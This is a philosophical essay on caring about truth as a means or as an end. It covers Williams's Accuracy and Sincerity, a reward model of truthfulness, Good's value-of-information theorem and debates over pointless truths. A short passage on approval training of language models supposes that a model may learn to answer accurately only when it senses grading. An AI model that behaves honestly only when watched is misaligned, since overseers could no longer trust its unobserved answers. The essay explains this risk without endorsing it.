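# Caring About Truth as a Means or as an End, and Whether Truthfulness Outlasts Its Rewards

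## What caring about truth for its own sake means

Concern for truth is an interest in finding out how things are and reporting them faithfully. Philosophers in ethics and the theory of knowledge distinguish two attitudes. A person has an *instrumental concern for truth* if she cares about truth only to the extent that it serves another end, such as her income or reputation. She has an *intrinsic concern for truth* if her concern does not depend on truth serving another end. True beliefs and honest reports usually bring benefits, so the two attitudes usually lead to the same conduct, and an observer has trouble telling them apart. This has become a practical problem since companies began training language models, which are computer programs that produce text, partly by rewarding answers that people approve of.

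Suppose a warehouse clerk has counted stock accurately for years. An auditor recounts a sample of her shelves every month, and errors cost her a bonus. One evening on a train, a stranger asks whether she has read the novel he is holding. She has not, but saying yes would make the conversation easier, and nobody will ever check. Her work record is excellent evidence about her next stock count but poor evidence about what she will tell the stranger, because she would have built the same record whether she cared about the truth or only about the bonus.

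### The worth of truth and the attitude of valuing it

The British philosopher Bernard Williams (2002) argued in *Truth and truthfulness* that the phrase "the value of truth" is, taken strictly, a mistake, because truth is a property of sentences and propositions, and such a property cannot have a value. He kept the phrase as shorthand for the value of wanting to know the truth, finding it out, and telling it to others. Queloz (2018), in *Williams's Pragmatic Genealogy and Self-Effacing Functionality*, explains the point with an example of Williams's. A woman believes, against all the evidence, that her child survived a crash. It matters enormously to her that the belief be true, but only because that would mean her child is alive.

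As Queloz points out, the phrase "the value of truthfulness" is ambiguous. It can mean one of the values people hold, as "the value of loyalty" does, or the good that holding this value does them. Someone may hold the value without any idea what good it does.

People also value things for their own sake that do not deserve it. Langton's *Objective and Unconditioned Value* (2007) gives the examples of a miser who values money for its own sake, although money is good only for what it brings, and a child who values a tattered teddy bear for its own sake, although it has no value at all. So evidence that some people care about truth for its own sake would not show that truth deserves it, since they might value truth the way the miser values money. And a proof that truth has worth in itself would not show that any particular person cares about it.

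The standard vocabulary for this distinction comes from the American philosopher Christine Korsgaard. Older writers opposed "intrinsic" value to "instrumental" value. Korsgaard's *Two distinctions in goodness* (1996, first published in 1983) argued that this pairing mixes up two contrasts. One is between final goods, or ends, and instrumental goods, or means. The other is between intrinsic goodness, which a thing has in itself, and extrinsic goodness, which it gets from some other source. Once the contrasts are separated, a thing can be good for its own sake because of something outside it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) cites Korsgaard's example of a gorgeously enamelled frying pan, which is good for its own sake because of the part it plays in people's lives. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen's *A Distinction in Value* (1999) adds the example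 of a dress that belonged to Princess Diana, which its admirers prize for its own sake because it was hers.

True belief looks like a case of the same kind. The belief that it is raining is the same belief whether or not it is raining, and the weather determines whether it is true. If believing truly is good for its own sake, then, its goodness seems to depend on a relation between the belief and the weather, which would make it final but not intrinsic in Korsgaard's strict sense. A defender of the older usage can reply that the good thing is the whole made up of the belief and the fact it matches, and that the relation lies inside that whole. This disagreement makes little difference to the debate about truthfulness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "intrinsic" in the traditional way, for the value a thing has for its own sake, and leaves open whether such value depends only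 on the thing's internal properties. In this looser sense, a thing's intrinsic value, if it has any, is a fact about the thing, while intrinsic concern is a fact about the person who has it.

Korsgaard allows only two ways of valuing a thing, as an end or as a means. Langton amends this scheme with the example of Rudolph, who values his wedding ring for the sake of his marriage, rather than for its own sake or for its effects. People can care about truth in a similar way. The clerk might refuse to lie in order to honour her late father, who never lied. Her honesty would then bring her nothing and would outlast the audits, but it would still derive from her feelings about her father and might lapse if they changed. Instrumental concern is thus only one kind of derivative concern, though it is the kind most vulnerable when rewards stop.

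### Accuracy and Sincerity

Williams divided truthfulness into two dispositions, capitalizing their names to mark the technical sense. Accuracy is the disposition to take care that one's beliefs are true, and Sincerity is the disposition to say what one believes. Reviewing the book for The New York Review of Books in 2003, the philosopher Colin McGinn wrote that Accuracy requires gathering the best evidence one reasonably can, weighing it impartially, staying open to counter-evidence, and resisting wishful thinking, propaganda and laziness.

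Accuracy is a matter of taking care to get things right, and a careful person can still be wrong. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews imagines a lookout who shouts that a bear is coming when it is an enemy in a bear costume. The lookout is wrong even though he observed as well as anyone could and said just what he believed. People can also reach true beliefs without taking care. McGinn mentions someone who is convinced by wishful thinking that he will win the lottery and then does, but he deserves no credit for having believed something true.

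McGinn concluded from cases like these that we can have a duty only to respect the evidence, since evidence is our only route to the truth, and that a further duty to believe what is true would be idle. Williams replied that evidence is by definition evidence that something is true. McGinn granted that this might be so but denied that it settled the matter. Whatever our duties are, though, a person can care about respecting the evidence without caring about the truth. Suppose the clerk has followed every counting procedure and then hears a rumour that a crate had slipped behind the racking. She could be content with her old figure if she cared only about having followed the procedures, but if she cares about how much stock there is, she will want to go back and look.

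Either disposition can exist without the other. McGinn imagines a cigarette company executive who knows exactly how harmful his product is but will not say so. He has the accurate belief but lacks Sincerity. In a second version, the executive sincerely says that cigarettes are harmless, after wishfully ignoring the best evidence. Levine writes in *Bernard Williams on truth as a virtue of the humanities* that it does not do much good to be sincere about childish fantasies, or to struggle to understand reality and then keep that understanding to oneself.

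Someone can care about knowing the truth but not about telling it, or the reverse. A recluse may passionately want to know how the stars move, yet lie without a qualm to get rid of visitors. His neighbour may be incapable of telling a lie, yet never bother to check anything. Each has some intrinsic concern for truth, but neither is truthful in the full sense.

### A model with three agents

A small piece of arithmetic makes the difference between the attitudes exact. Suppose that an agent speaks truly in a context *c* when

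*v* + *r*(*c*) > *g*(*c*).

Here *v* is the weight the agent gives to truth itself, which is the same in every context. The term *r*(*c*) is the reward for accuracy in context *c*, including any penalties that accuracy avoids, and *g*(*c*) is the gain from falsehood, which may be money, the comfort of a pleasant belief, or the effort saved by not finding out. All three are in the same units.

An agent with a purely instrumental concern has *v* = 0. An agent with an intrinsic concern has *v* above 0, set here to 3. A third agent tells the truth from habit, without weighing anything, so the inequality does not apply to it. The clerk could be any of the three. The table shows her in four situations, with invented numbers.

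| Situation | *r* | *g* | Instrumental agent (*v* = 0) | Intrinsic agent (*v* = 3) | Habitual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An auditor will check her stock count | 10 | 4 | 10 > 4: speaks truly | 13 > 4: speaks truly | speaks truly |
| The stranger asks about the novel | 0 | 2 | 0 < 2: lies | 3 > 2: speaks truly | speaks truly |
| A passer-by idly asks the colour of her front door | 0 | 0 | 0 = 0: no reason either way | 3 > 0: speaks truly | speaks truly |
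| Her manager pays her to hide a shortfall | 0 | 8 | 0 < 8: lies | 3 < 8: lies | speaks truly |

When nothing is at stake, an agent that values truth only as a means has no motive either to lie or to tell the truth. It will probably give the first answer that comes to mind, which for most people is the true one, and an onlooker could easily mistake this for honesty.

The intrinsic agent lies in the last row, which is consistent with caring about truth for its own sake, because that does not require caring about truth above everything else. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Value* distinguishes between undermined and overridden considerations. An *undermined* consideration no longer counts at all, as the medical case for annual check-ups would lapse for a woman who had become immune to disease. An *overridden* consideration still counts, but something else outweighs it.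 The instrumental agent's reason for accuracy is undermined on the train, where no reward depends on it, while the intrinsic agent's reason is overridden in the manager's office. The intrinsic agent would have refused a bribe worth 2, and an agent with *v* = 9 would have refused the bribe worth 8.

The habitual agent has the best record of the three but, at least in this pure form, no concern for truth. The model leaves out how real habits weaken and fail under pressure.

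One objection to the model is that truthful people do not calculate whether to tell the truth. McGinn agrees with Williams that they tell it spontaneously, and he gives an example. An acquaintance asks whether you have seen the $100 bill he left lying about. You have just spotted it under a plate and could keep it by lying, but you blurt out that it is right here. Someone who stopped to compare *v* with $100 would already seem a little less honest. The objection is fair as a description of how truthful people think, but the inequality describes which option the agent chooses and need not describe the agent's thoughts. A person whose *v* is high enough may never notice the bribe. The objection still raises a difficulty, because if intrinsic concern at its best is spontaneous, it looks very much like habit from the outside.

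### What behaviour can reveal about *v*

Rearranging the inequality gives *v* > *g* − *r*, which is all an observer learns about *v* when an agent who weighs these quantities speaks truly. In the audited stock count, *g* − *r* is 4 − 10, so a correct count shows only that *v* is greater than −6. The instrumental agent would count correctly, and so would an agent with a mild taste for falsehood and a *v* of −2. A thousand correct counts would establish only the same bound. An observer therefore cannot tell from behaviour in contexts where accuracy is checked and rewarded whether an agent gives truth any weight of its own.

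We learn more about *v* from situations in which falsehood is rewarded more than accuracy. If the clerk tells the stranger the truth, her *v* is above 2. If she then takes the manager's money, it is at most 8.

These bounds hold only if the observer is right about the rest of the clerk's situation. One easy mistake is to overlook a check that the clerk expects but nobody has planned. Suppose she thinks there is one chance in ten that the stranger knows her employer, and that she would lose 30 if caught in a lie. Her expected reward for accuracy is then 3, which is more than the 2 she would gain by lying, so she tells the truth even if her *v* is zero. Her choice depends on the *r* she expects, which may stay above zero even after the observer has removed every actual check.

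She may also be telling the truth out of habit. Raising the bribe to 8 would distinguish a habitual agent from one with *v* = 3, who would accept it, but not from one with *v* = 9, who would also refuse. So truthful behaviour without reward is better evidence of intrinsic concern than truthful behaviour with reward, but it is not proof.

Accuracy provides some further evidence. A habit of saying what one believes does not make anyone go back to the warehouse at night to look behind the racking. Queloz lists persistence in the face of obstacles to inquiry and resistance to self-deception among the expressions of truthfulness, and these show themselves partly in private, where there is no listener to please. In the London Review of Books essay *Why Philosophy Needs History*, Williams took people's recognition that self-deceit is in itself not the best of states as a sign that they value truth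 beyond its usefulness. People can acquire habits of checking too, so this evidence narrows the possibilities but doesn't settle the question.

### Approval training and generalisation

The same problem faces anyone who tries to produce truthfulness by rewarding it. *Approval training* means shaping behaviour by rewarding what an evaluator judges good. Parents do it with praise, and developers do it to language models, whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers. The model produces several answers to a question. A person, or a second program built to predict people's judgements, scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. The developers repeat this over a very large number of questions. They never write an instruction to value truth into the numbers. They keep whatever settings earn good scores, and because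 evaluators make mistakes, inaccurate answers can score well. *Generalisation* is the way behaviour learned in training carries over to situations that training did not contain. Training scores do not determine how a model will generalise, because many different settings of the numbers produce the same answers to the training questions but different answers to others. Even if every evaluator were perfectly reliable, the training questions would all be rewarded contexts, like the clerk's audited shelves. A model that answered every one accurately might have acquired something that works like *v*, a habit of accurate answering, or a sensitivity to signs that someone is grading.

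## What true beliefs do for an agent's projects

An agent who doesn't care about truth for its own sake can still have excellent reasons to want true beliefs, because people act on what they believe and often fail when they are wrong. On the instrumental account, true beliefs are valuable only because they are useful. This account applies to people with almost any goals and extends beyond their current projects. It works less well for false beliefs that help, and it gives people a much better reason to want true beliefs than to tell others the truth.

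### The argument from success

Horwich (1998), in *Truth*, explains how truth leads to success by looking at beliefs about means, which have the form "if I do A, then S will come about". The argument has five steps:

1. An agent wants S.
2. She believes that if she does A, then S will come about.
3. Because of this desire and this belief, she does A.
4. Her belief is true, so if she does A, then S comes about.
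5. S therefore comes about, and she has what she wanted.

*Truths are Valuable, Truth isn't* (auf der Straße, 2013) gives the example of someone who wants to be immortal and believes that green pills make people immortal. She swallows some, and if her belief is true, she gets what she wants.

So far this covers only beliefs about means. But people infer those beliefs from other beliefs, and the conclusions are more likely to be true if the premises are true. Horwich adds that we can rule out very few of our beliefs as possible premises. The woman with the pills also relies on her beliefs about which bottle they are in and how well she sees colours.

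Nor does she have to be certain of anything. Suppose she gives each act *x* an expected value,

*V*(*S*₁)*B*(*S*₁/*x*) + *V*(*S*₂)*B*(*S*₂/*x*) + ...,

where *V* is the value she places on an outcome and *B* is how strongly she believes that *x* would bring it about. If *B* is high for the outcome that would really follow and low for the rest, the expected value of each act will be close to what she would really get from it, and she is more likely to choose the best one. Horwich claims only a tendency here. He grants that a false belief sometimes happens to produce the best result, and that some truths cost more to find out than they are worth.

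Frankfurt's *On Truth* (2006) makes the same case with examples from everyday life. People need to know what they can safely eat, how to dress for the climate, where the fault lines and avalanches are, how to do their jobs and how to raise their children. Frankfurt thinks that complete indifference to truth would soon be fatal, and that this is hard for anyone to overlook.

Most people want to stay alive, but a sceptic might ask about someone with very unusual goals. In *Epistemic Normativity*, Kornblith (1993) asks why it should matter to a person that one of her beliefs is unjustified. It would matter if she wanted the truth, but Kornblith doubts that all human beings share any particular goal, so he looks for an answer that depends only on her having goals, whatever they are.

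His example is a choice between two toasters. The buyer works out what would follow from buying each one, puts a value on each consequence, and adds up the values. At every stage she relies on her own beliefs about the toasters, about what she values, and about arithmetic. If those beliefs are wrong, she has no reason to care which toaster gets the higher total. This holds whether she wants crisp toast or wants her guests to envy her.

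Kornblith was arguing against Stephen Stich, who had proposed in *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990) that we judge ways of forming beliefs by how well they get us the things we value for themselves, such as health, happiness and the welfare of our children. Stich did not think that truth was one of those things for most people. He even thought that most of us, on reflection, would find no instrumental value in having true beliefs, a claim that Loewer (1993) calls astonishing in *The Value of Truth*. Kornblith replies that Stich's standard is self-defeating. If a buyer cares only about happiness, and her mind forms whatever beliefs make her happiest, she will believe whatever is most pleasant about which toaster will make her happier. She may well buy the worse toaster as a result, so even she has a reason to want a mind that forms true beliefs.

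Kornblith accepts that a mind needs other qualities, such as speed, because an accurate calculation is useless if it comes too late. He acknowledges that his argument makes the value of truth purely instrumental. He says he would welcome an argument that everyone must value truth for itself, but he does not see how to give one.

### Useful truths and truth in general

Someone buying a toaster needs the truth about toasters, but not obviously about anything else. The New Republic's *Up From Bullshit*, a review of Frankfurt's book, complains that his defence of truth is piecemeal. An engineer needs certain facts to design a structure and a doctor needs others to cure a patient, but neither has to care about "truth as such".

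The philosopher Michael Lynch thinks it is good to believe that snow is white if and only if snow is white, because it is good in general to have true beliefs. "auf der Straße" reverses this explanation and starts from particular cases. Suppose a woman wants to live, believes that green pills make people immortal, and takes one. If she becomes immortal, that is because green pills make people immortal, she believed it, and she wanted to live. Children discover in one case after another that they do better when things are as they believed, and eventually generalise. They need the word "true" only to state the generalisation, because nobody could list all the cases.

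He relies on Horwich's minimalism, the theory that there is little more to truth than the fact that the proposition that snow is white is true if and only if snow is white. He concludes from this that truth is not a genuine property and so cannot have value, although many particular truths do.

The first part of this seems right. The success argument gives us reasons to want particular true beliefs, and a general preference for true belief summarises those reasons without adding another. The conclusion about truth itself is harder to accept. A person could want to believe that snow is white only if snow is white, and likewise for every other proposition. She could want this for its own sake without any theory of truth as a substantial property. Horwich himself defends a norm that we should want our beliefs to be true and, according to Lee's *Horwich on the Value of Truth*, considers the value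 it expresses a moral one. So minimalism is compatible with caring about truth for its own sake, though the success argument does not support such a concern.

### What information is worth

Decision theory can measure how useful a particular truth is. Suppose the probability of rain is 0.4. Taking an umbrella is worth 7 whether it rains or not. Leaving it at home is worth 10 if the day is dry and 0 if it is wet, so its expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. Someone who knows only the probability should therefore take the umbrella and get 7.

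Now suppose she can find out for certain whether it will rain before she goes. On dry days she leaves the umbrella and gets 10, and on wet days she takes it and gets 7. Her expected payoff is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 7 = 8.8. The knowledge is therefore worth 1.8 to her, but it would be worth nothing to someone who is staying indoors.

Forecasts that are sometimes wrong are worth less. The table assumes that a forecast is equally reliable on wet and dry days. After a forecast of rain, she should take the umbrella in every case.

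| Forecast | Chance of a dry day after it predicts "dry" | Best choice after it predicts "dry" | Expected payoff overall | Worth of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 7 | – |
| Right 60% of the time | 0.69 | Take the umbrella | 7 | 0 |
| Right 80% of the time | 0.86 | Leave it | 7.88 | 0.88 |
| Always right | 1 | Leave it | 8.8 | 1.8 |

She learns something about the weather from the 60 per cent forecast, but the forecast has no instrumental value because it never changes what she should do.

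The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that these figures could never have been negative. In expectation, looking at free evidence before choosing is at least as good as choosing without it, and it is strictly better unless some one act would be best whatever the evidence turned out to be. In symbols, if the evidence has possible results *e*, and *EU* is the expected payoff of an act *a*, then

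max over *a* of *EU*(*a*) ≤ the sum over *e* of *P*(*e*) × [max over *a* of *EU*(*a* given *e*)].

The proof starts from the fact that the present expected payoff of any act is the average of its expected payoffs after each possible result, weighted by the probabilities of the results. An agent who chooses now must take the same act whatever the result. If she looks first, she can still take that act every time, or switch whenever another act has a higher expected payoff, so she cannot do worse on average.

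Good needed several assumptions:

- The evidence costs no money, time or effort.
- The agent expects to revise her probabilities by the standard rule, which replaces the probability of rain with its probability given what she has learned, and then to choose the act with the highest expected payoff.
- The same acts are open to her afterwards.
- Looking changes neither the weather nor the payoffs, so she must not mind knowing.

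The result is also about averages, calculated with the agent's own probabilities. With the 80 per cent forecast, 8 days in every 100 will be wet despite a forecast of "dry", and on those days she gets 0 instead of the 7 she would have got without the forecast.

For an agent who cares about truth only as a means, the theorem is a strong reason not to avoid free evidence but a weaker reason to seek it out, because evidence that could not affect any of the agent's choices has no value to them.

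### False beliefs that help

In *Truth is not (very) Intrinsically Valuable*, Wrenn recounts Stich's well-known case of a traveller who would be better off with a false belief about when his flight leaves. He is right about the time, so he catches the plane and dies when it crashes. If he had thought it left an hour later, he would have missed it and lived.

As Wrenn points out, such cases do not show that true belief lacks intrinsic value, since the value of the traveller's life may outweigh it. They also do little damage to the instrumental account. Only someone who knew about the crash could have told the traveller in advance to get the departure time wrong, and if he had known about it too, he would have stayed at home. His true belief was a good bet that turned out badly, like leaving the umbrella behind after a misleading forecast.

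False beliefs that help regularly are harder to explain away. In an example auf der Straße takes from Lynch, a climber with no talent thinks she can reach a certain summit, and so gets further up than she would if she judged her abilities correctly. The belief makes her try harder, so luck has little to do with her progress. The example also violates one of Good's assumptions, since learning the truth about her ability would change how well she climbs.

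Psychologists disagree about how common such cases are. In *Illusion and Well-Being*, Taylor and Brown (1988) reviewed extensive research and concluded that mentally healthy people typically overrate themselves, their control over events and their prospects, and that these illusions help them be happy, care about others and work productively. In *Overly Positive Self-Evaluations and Personality*, Colvin, Block and Funder (1995) compared people's accounts of themselves with the judgements of trained examiners and friends, and found that people who overrated themselves tended to have poor social skills and be less well adjusted. Part of the difficulty is that illusion is hard to measure. If most people in a survey say they are better than the typical person, some of them must be wrong, but the survey doesn't show which ones, and the happiest people may be those whose high ratings of themselves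 are accurate.

Lopez and Fuxjager (2012), whom auf der Straße quotes, connect self-deception with the "winner effect", the increased ability to win fights after earlier victories. They think self-deception can produce a similar advantage by giving people positive beliefs about themselves. But they add that past wins or justified true beliefs can do the same. This suggests that the advantage comes from confidence and that false beliefs are only one way to get it, though a person of modest ability may have no other way.

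Groups have comforting beliefs too. The New Republic gives the example of Scots who see the short kilt and clan tartan as part of a wild and romantic past, although neither existed before the eighteenth century. All this evidence falls well short of proving Stich's general claim, but it suggests that in some areas, especially in what people think of themselves, the useful beliefs predictably differ from the true ones.

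### Evidence about things nobody wants to know

The philosopher Thomas Kelly raised a different objection in *Epistemic Rationality as Instrumental Rationality* (2003). People have reasons to believe what their evidence supports even on subjects they do not care about, or would rather know nothing about. Suppose you are looking forward to a film and a friend blurts out the ending. You wanted not to know it, and knowing it serves none of your other goals. You still have a very good reason to believe the film ends that way, because someone who has seen it just told you.

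Grimm gives a similar case in *Epistemic Normativity*, a chapter with the same title as Kornblith's paper. On a whim, you glance over your desk and decide that there are eighteen specks of dust on it. Nobody cares how many there are, but your belief is still open to criticism because you hardly counted.

An instrumentalist can answer that we criticise the belief because it breaks a policy of following the evidence, and that the policy is useful even where a particular belief is not. McGrath, in *Kornblith on Epistemic Normativity*, tests this answer by comparing following the evidence with wearing a seatbelt. When he moves his car a few feet from the driveway to a quiet street, his only reason to buckle up is that he has a good general policy of doing so, and a little discomfort would outweigh that reason. Evidence gives much stronger reasons. McGrath imagines that he believes his cat is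 outside, and then his wife remarks how cute it looks asleep on the bookshelf. He now has a powerful reason to give up his belief, and that reason concerns the cat rather than the benefits of being generally accurate.

This seems to be a good objection to the claim that every reason for a belief comes from the believer's goals. McGrath still accepts that we have practical reasons to want our beliefs to follow the evidence in general, which he treats as a separate matter. Kelly's cases also don't show that people care about truth for its own sake, since the filmgoer has a reason to believe what she heard but wishes she had not heard it.

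### How far usefulness extends

McGrath also finds a gap in the toaster argument. Kornblith assumed that a mind designed to make its owner happy would have mostly false beliefs. A better design would be accurate about toasters, oncoming cars and steep drops, and go wrong only where error is pleasant and safe, perhaps about the owner's own merits, politics or religion. Kornblith shows that we have a reason to want accurate minds, but not that we have more reason to want them than to want selectively accurate ones.

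The best reply is that selective accuracy is too expensive. Let *f* be the share of questions on which a false belief would be more useful than a true one, *b* the average gain from the false belief on those questions, and *s* the cost, per question, of telling the two sorts apart. Even with perfect sorting, being selective pays only if

*f* × *b* > *s*.

If false beliefs help on one question in twenty, with an average gain of 2, an agent who holds them only where they help gains 0.1 per question. If she loses 0.2 per question to the effort of identifying those cases, she loses twice what she gains. The loss may often be larger, because the surest way to learn whether a false belief would be harmless is to find out the truth first, and by then it is hard to believe anything else. False beliefs also lead to other mistakes, because people use their beliefs as premises. For example, a climber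 who overrates her ability may pack too little rope.

Whether *s* is that high is an empirical question, as McGrath says. For scattered cases such as the departure time, *s* is probably high. But people who flatter themselves do not seem to sort questions deliberately. If they tend towards flattering answers on one kind of subject, *s* may be close to zero there, and the reply is then weakest where the evidence for useful illusions is strongest.

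The instrumentalist's other reply is that people don't know what they will need to know later. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that a friend will call the person who is staying indoors and ask her out for a walk. If she would have no chance to check the weather then, checking it now is worth 0.1 × 1.8 = 0.18, so she should check if the time and effort of checking count for less than that. If she could look out of the window when the friend calls, checking now is worth nothing. Unknown future needs therefore matter most for facts that are hard to find out later, and for skills and habits of inquiry, which take years to acquire and help with problems that nobody can list in advance.

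Together, the two replies extend concern for truth well beyond present projects. A sensible instrumentalist would train herself to be accurate in general, rather than ask whether the answer to each question will be useful. Most of the time, she would behave as if the weight she gave to truth itself (*v* in the earlier model) were above zero.

But this concern still depends on her future. Wrenn mentions someone whose last days would be more pleasant if he did not know they were his last. If his affairs are in order and he has no decisions left to make, he has almost no future needs, and so almost no instrumental reason to face the facts. Someone who cared about truth for its own sake would still have a reason to face them. The replies also give no reason to want truths that nobody will ever have a use for.

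### Why it favours Accuracy over Sincerity

All these arguments are about the beliefs a person acts on, so they support Accuracy in Williams's sense. They support Sincerity much less, because a sincere statement mainly benefits the listener. Suppose a woman knows the day will be dry, and a neighbour with the payoffs in the umbrella example asks her about the weather. If she tells him the truth and he believes her, he leaves his umbrella at home and gets 10 instead of 7. Her own payoff is the same whatever she tells him, unless she rents out umbrellas, in which case it is higher if she says it will rain.

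Accurate beliefs are useful even to a liar. If she lies to her neighbour, she needs to know what he can see from his own window and what he has already heard, or he will catch her lying. Kornblith's argument gives her as strong a reason to form accurate beliefs as it gives an honest person, but it gives her no reason to share them.

Frankfurt also argues that civilisations need large quantities of reliable information and cannot safely tolerate people who encourage indifference to the difference between true and false. This gives a society a reason to promote sincerity, but it gives each member much less reason to be sincere, since one lie seldom does a society noticeable harm. The book summary *On Bullshit and On Truth by Harry Frankfurt* notes that many individuals can remain free riders. The umbrella owner may want to live among truthful people because she depends on what they tell her,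 but she can still lie to her neighbour unless she expects him to find out and stop trusting her.

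## Whether truth is worth having when it is useless

If a truth that will never be useful is still worth having, true belief must be good for its own sake. Many philosophers think it obvious that true belief is good, and Whiting, in *The Good and the True*, quotes several who call this uncontroversial. Vollmer, in *Epistemic value as attributive goodness*, reports that most authors think many true beliefs are valuable to some degree, but treats it as undecided whether all of them are.

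Anyone who defends the intrinsic value of truth has to hold that being true makes a belief better, in itself, than error or ignorance. Wrenn points out that if the value lay only in having beliefs, false ones would be just as good as true ones.

### The argument from curiosity

The usual argument starts from the fact that people are curious. Alvin Goldman gives the example of the extinction of the dinosaurs, which fascinates us although knowing its cause would not change our lives. Grimm (2008), in *Epistemic Goals and Epistemic Values*, quotes Goldman's conclusion that people often want and enjoy the truth for its own sake, so we should not be surprised if intellectual standards treat true belief as valuable apart from its practical benefits. William Alston also connects our curiosity with the intrinsic value we place on truth, and Michael Lynch writes that we sometimes want to know simply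 for the sake of knowing.

Grimm compares curiosity to thirst. Drinking keeps the body working, but quenching a thirst also seems good in its own right. Unlike thirst, curiosity seems to have no limits, since a curious person might take an interest in anything. Lynch accordingly holds that it is good to believe a proposition, however trivial, if and only if the proposition is true, although other considerations can outweigh this good.

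Curiosity shows that people care about some truths for their own sake, but it does not show that those truths deserve it, just as a miser's love of money does not show that money is good in itself. Curiosity also seems too selective to support Lynch's principle. Grimm imagines someone who sits down in a library, notices a sheet of paper lying face down on the desk, and turns it over. If truth as such attracted her, she could just as well count the specks of dust on the desk or form new true beliefs by joining any two she already has with "and", but hardly anyone is tempted to do either.

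### Pointless truths and omniscience

A *pointless truth* brings the believer nothing except whatever value lies in believing truly. Wrenn's examples are whether the number of blades of grass in his back yard is prime, and the ratio of Smiths in Smithville, Tennessee, to Joneses in Jonesboro, Arkansas. A truth may be pointless for one person and not for another, but these are pointless for nearly everyone. Kvanvig (2009), in *Pointless Truth*, thinks we lack interest in such truths because our time and mental powers are limited and we have more pressing things to do. In his view, they would be good to have, but not worth the effort.

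To support this, Kvanvig imagines a being with no unmet needs and no cognitive limits. He argues that the ideal state for its mind would include knowing every truth, and claims that millennia of theology support him. A being that missed even one pointless truth would not be omniscient, so every pointless truth must contribute something to the ideal. Lynch agrees that if believing the truth had no downsides, it would be good to believe everything that is true and nothing else. Kvanvig adds that his view explains why people are right to do metaphysics, or to explore the universe just to find out what is there.

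Wrenn restates the argument as a comparison between a totally omniscient being and a practically omniscient one, which knows every truth that matters and no pointless ones. Kvanvig doubts that the second being is possible, because it would have to know which truths are pointless, and therefore know those truths. Wrenn replies that it could know that the question about the grass has a pointless answer without knowing the answer. He grants that the totally omniscient being seems better in an important way.

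The appeal to theology is weaker than it looks. Wrenn suspects that people describe God as omniscient because they already think of omniscience as an ideal. If so, the tradition is evidence of what people value, but not of what is valuable. Grimm notes that what is good for God may not be good for us. Theologians have traditionally counted simplicity (not being complex) among God's perfections, but it would be disastrous for a human being.

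Grimm also rejects the explanation that we decline to count dust only because it takes time and effort. He says that if he were immortal and counting dust ever seemed worth doing, immortality would be a dreary prospect. Kvanvig could answer that tedium is also a reason not to count, even if the knowledge has value. To test Kvanvig's view, we have to imagine knowing the number of motes without having to count them, and in that case it is harder to be sure that the knowledge would be worthless.

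### The headache test

Since other things can outweigh an intrinsic good, as the doomed traveller's life outweighed his true belief, Wrenn asks how good truth is. The argument from omniscience shows at most that truth is worth having when we give up nothing for it, so he looks at what people ought to be willing to give up for it.

Suppose you can become totally omniscient, but only with a headache, or practically omniscient without one. Wrenn claims that however short the headache is, you would not be undervaluing truth if you refused it. One person might accept three seconds of mild discomfort for a new pointless truth, and another might accept three minutes. He sees no grounds for saying that either of them has made a mistake. His argument is this:

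1. If truth were intrinsically better than some other intrinsic good, there would be a price in discomfort, or in other goods, that people ought to pay for pointless truths, because it is a mistake to prefer the worse to the better.
2. There is no such price.
3. So truth is not intrinsically better than any other intrinsic good. It is either the least of the intrinsic goods or not one at all.

Wrenn contrasts truth with pleasure and beauty. Someone is mistaken about what matters if they would not give up one more bite of chocolate cake to save the *Mona Lisa*, or would not accept a tiny loss of beauty for a huge gain in pleasure.

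Wrenn argues that truth is sometimes easy to compare with other goods. If you could either end starvation forever or learn the ratio of Smiths to Joneses, you should obviously end starvation. This example answers the objection that truth may fail the test only because nobody can compare it with comfort or beauty.

Wrenn's contrast with beauty is not quite fair, however, because he compares a great painting with extremely trivial truths. A better match for a million pointless truths would be a million pebbles, each made slightly prettier, at the bottom of an ocean where nobody will see them. Refusing to endure a headache for the sake of those pebbles does not seem to be a mistake either. If that is right, either beauty also has no intrinsic value, or the test cannot detect value that comes in very small amounts.

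Wrenn also compares truth with other intellectual goods by imagining two oracles who make only pointless pronouncements. Oracle A is right 60 per cent of the time, but what she says sounds implausible and she gives no reasons. Oracle B is right 59.9 per cent of the time and gives convincing reasons. You must choose one, and afterwards you will remember only the beliefs you got from her. Wrenn thinks you could reasonably choose B, so truth is not always worth more than justification.

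This verdict depends heavily on how often B is right. If she were right only one time in ten, it would seem foolish to choose her for her convincing reasons, and then there would be something people ought to give up for pointless truths. Wrenn could reply that good reasons are valuable only as signs of truth, so giving them up for truth means losing nothing of independent value. That reply is plausible, but it treats truth as the more basic of the two goods.

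### From very little value to none

Wrenn first argues that the intrinsic value of truth is as small as it could be, and then that it is zero. If each pointless truth had some value of its own, enough of them would be worth enduring a ten-minute headache. But he thinks that nobody would be making a mistake by refusing the headache, even for a billion pointless truths. He concludes that the best explanation is that a pointless truth has no intrinsic value.

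The arithmetic behind this is simple. If each pointless truth is worth *a* and the headache costs *h*, then *n* of them are worth more than the headache whenever

*n* × *a* > *h*.

With *h* = 10 and *a* equal to one millionth, more than ten million truths would be enough. Some number of truths will be enough for any *a* above zero, however small, if the values add up in this way.

Pointless truths would not add up in this way if each new one were worth less than the one before. If the first is worth 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/4 and so on, the total gets closer and closer to 2 without reaching it. No number of them could then make up for a headache worth −10, even though each has some value. Wrenn mentions this possibility in a footnote and sets it aside. He says that if something is intrinsically good, its goodness should depend only on its own characteristics, not on how many other true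 beliefs the person has.

That is a good answer if "intrinsic" has its strict sense. But Korsgaard's frying pan is good for its own sake partly because of its place in people's lives, and if true belief were good in that way, its value could well depend on what else the believer knows. The diminishing-value view has a different weakness. In the example, the first truth has a value of 1, so it ought to be worth enduring a headache with a disvalue of only 0.5, but Wrenn claims that people may refuse a headache of any length. A defender of the view has to say that Wrenn is wrong about the very shortest headaches. This is not absurd, since Wrenn admits that extremely faint and fleeting experiences are hard cases.

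Wrenn's argument leaves open another possibility, that truth matters only when two options are equal in every other respect. Avoiding even a mild headache would then matter more than learning any number of pointless truths, but learning a pointless truth would still be better than ignorance if nothing else were lost. This fits the boldest version of Wrenn's own thesis, that any amount of any other good is better than any amount of truth alone.

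The table shows what each hypothesis implies about a person who turns pointless truths down.

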